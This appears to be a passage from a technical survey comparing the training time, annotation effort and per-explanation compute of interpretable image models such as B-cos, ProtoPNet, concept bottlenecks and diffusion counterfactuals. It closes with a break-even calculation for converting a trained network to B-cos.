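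Converting a trained network into a B-cos network is on average five times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch, but the speed-up varies widely between networks. Arya and colleagues trained for up to 90 epochs, or passes through the dataset, and noted when the converted network matched the one trained from scratch. DenseNet-121 did so after 18 epochs, a speed-up of 5, while ViT-L needed 66, a speed-up of only 1.4. The average excludes two large transformers whose converted versions never matched the ones trained from scratch.

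The speed-up also doesn't apply to the final accuracies, which the converted networks reached only after the full 90 epochs. Some of those accuracies were higher than the ordinary networks', but mostly because of the extra training. When Arya and colleagues trained the ordinary networks for another 90 epochs too, the ordinary networks were more accurate than the converted ones in ten of 12 cases, by 0.2 to 2.8 points.

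A conversion run took one to two days on four GPUs, or eight for transformers. Converting CLIP with a larger set of captioned images took 28 days for 90 epochs. For language models, Wang and colleagues avoid a separate run by converting the model during the fine-tuning that a new task requires anyway.

### Training prototype and part models

ProtoPNet's staged training takes longer than ordinary training. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) compared it with KMEx, which trains an ordinary ResNet-34 and then clusters its features to obtain prototypes. The times cover the full training on one older GPU:

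| Dataset | ResNet-34 with KMEx (s) | ProtoPNet (s) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 346 | 3,597 |
| CIFAR-10 | 626 | 6,441 |
| STL-10 (ten object classes) | 182 | 733 |
| CelebA | 3,975 | 20,885 |

On CIFAR-10, ProtoPNet's schedule had five warm-up epochs, 35 main training epochs with a projection every ten, and five epochs for the last layer. The ordinary network needed 30 epochs. The longer schedule explains only part of the tenfold difference. The rest presumably comes from comparing patches with prototypes and searching the training set during projection.

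KMEx is only a partial substitute because its prototypes represent whole images. A version with patch prototypes reached 70.0% accuracy on CUB-200, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary network.

Once trained, ProtoPNet is nearly as fast as an ordinary classifier. On CelebA it took 0.21 seconds per image, compared with 0.19 for KMEx. Some of the single-image times are unreliable, as in the 13-method benchmark. For example, ProtoPNet took 0.011 seconds on MNIST but 0.204 on a clothing dataset with images of the same size.

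For ProtoViT, *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) reports about 16 hours of training on the bird dataset, similar to ProtoPool.

IsoPartFormer, by Tomczyk and colleagues, needs more compute at prediction time because it encodes up to six parts separately. The parts don't overlap, so each patch token passes through the 40 layers once. But with six parts, each part also belongs to five of the 15 pairs, and every pair passes through the last four layers again. That adds $5 \times 4 = 20$ layers per token, about half an ordinary pass. Finding the parts takes at least one more pass over the whole image. Training needs comparatively little compute because the first 36 layers stay frozen and the system stores their outputs, so only the last four layers train, for ten epochs.

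### Labels for concepts, rules and sentences

A concept bottleneck needs little extra computation but may need a lot of annotation. Labelling 112 attributes in each of the 11,788 photographs in CUB-200 takes 1.3 million judgements, or about 730 hours of work at an assumed two seconds each.

Labelling each species once would take only 22,400 judgements, but some labels would then be wrong for individual photographs. Label-free models need no annotators and run CLIP only once per image and once per phrase.

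Learning rules from a trained network takes one forward pass per training image, and the rule learner itself should need far less computation than training a network. The version that retrains the network first also needs computation for that training. Most of the human work is naming the filters. At ten masks per filter, a NeSyFOLD rule set with 131 conditions may need up to 1,310 masks.

The bird-description network of 2016 needed nearly 59,000 sentences written by people. A general vision-language model needs no new labels, but it runs once for every token (a word or word fragment) it writes. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 7 billion parameters that reads 400 tokens of image and question and writes 100 therefore performs about 7 trillion operations. If the same model also classifies the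 image, the explanation adds only the computation for the 100 written tokens.

### Seconds per counterfactual image

Diffusion counterfactuals are the most expensive explanations covered here. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) introduces a method called TIME and compares its cost with two earlier ones:

| Method | Trillion operations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
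| DiME | 1,004 | 163 |
| ACE | 279 | 62 |
| TIME | 98 | 45 |

DiME performs ten times as many operations as TIME but takes less than four times as long, so operation counts predict running time only roughly. DiME also needs the classifier's gradients, while TIME treats the classifier as a black box.

Most of DiME's computation comes from running the diffusion model roughly 1,800 times per image. *MaskDiME* needs about 60 runs because it estimates each clean picture in a single step. This is consistent with its measured speed, which was more than 30 times that of DiME and 2.5 times that of FastDiME.

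With the shortcut alone, the method flipped only 55% of labels and produced unrealistic faces. Stronger gradients raised the flip rate to 100%, and limiting the edit to selected regions made the images realistic again. The method needs no further training if a suitable diffusion model already exists.

### The families side by side

| Family | Extra training | Computation per explanation | Extra human labelling | Access to the model |
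|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, Grad-CAM | None | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | None | Gradients; Grad-CAM also needs features |
| Rollout | None | 1 forward pass | None | Attention weights |
| AttnLRP | None | 1 forward, 1 modified backward pass | None | All layers |
| Integrated Gradients | None | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step | None | Gradients |
| Occlusion, RISE, LIME | None | Often hundreds or thousands of forward passes | None | Inputs and outputs |
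| BagNet | Full training | 1 forward pass | None | Control of design and training |
| B-cos | Full training or conversion | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | None | Control of training, or weights to convert |
| Concept bottleneck | Concept and label predictors | 1 forward pass | Concept labels, unless a language model supplies phrases | Features or control of training |
| Prototype network | Staged training, or a new last stage | 1 forward pass | None | Features or control of training |
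| Isolated parts | Part finder and last layers | Roughly 2 to 3 forward passes | None | Weights of the backbone |
| Rules over filters | Rule learning, sometimes retraining | 1 forward pass | Masks for naming filters | Hidden features |
| Separate sentence network | Sentence network | 1 small step per word | Descriptions of images | Features and label |
| Vision-language model | None if used as it is | 1 pass per written token | None | Text and image interface |
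| Diffusion counterfactual | Diffusion model, unless one exists | Dozens to thousands of diffusion runs | None | Gradients, or outputs only for TIME |

### When extra training pays for itself

At the benchmark's speeds, explaining a million images takes about 7 hours with Grad-CAM, 133 with Integrated Gradients, 413 with LIME and 3,059 (more than four months) with occlusion. Even TIME, at 45 seconds per counterfactual, would take 521 days on one GPU.

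A costlier training run pays for itself if it makes each explanation cheaper and people need enough of them. If the extra training takes $T$ seconds of GPU time, and an explanation takes $c_p$ seconds with a post-hoc method and $c_d$ seconds with the interpretable model, the break-even number of explanations is

$$n = \frac{T}{c_p - c_d}.$$

Suppose a company has a trained ResNet and is considering converting it to a B-cos network. Conversion takes one to two days on four GPUs, or 96 to 192 GPU-hours. If a B-cos explanation takes 60% longer than Grad-CAM, it takes 42 ms, which is 1.45 seconds less than LIME. The GPU time saved would then equal the time spent on conversion after about 240,000 to 480,000 explanations. These figures combine times from different GPUs, so they show only the order of magnitude.

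The slower predictions change the result if people request explanations only occasionally. Suppose an ordinary prediction takes 10 ms and a B-cos prediction 16 ms. If users request explanations for 1% of predictions, the company saves an average of 14.5 ms of explanation time per prediction but loses 6 ms to the slower network. It now takes about 41 to 82 million predictions to recover the computing time used for the conversion. If users request explanations for fewer than one prediction in 240, the company never recovers that time.

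The conversion doesn't save computing time over Grad-CAM at any volume, so the reason to choose it would have to be a more faithful explanation. A company that has no classifier yet must train one anyway, so the B-cos version adds only the extra computing time its training takes compared with a standard classifier.
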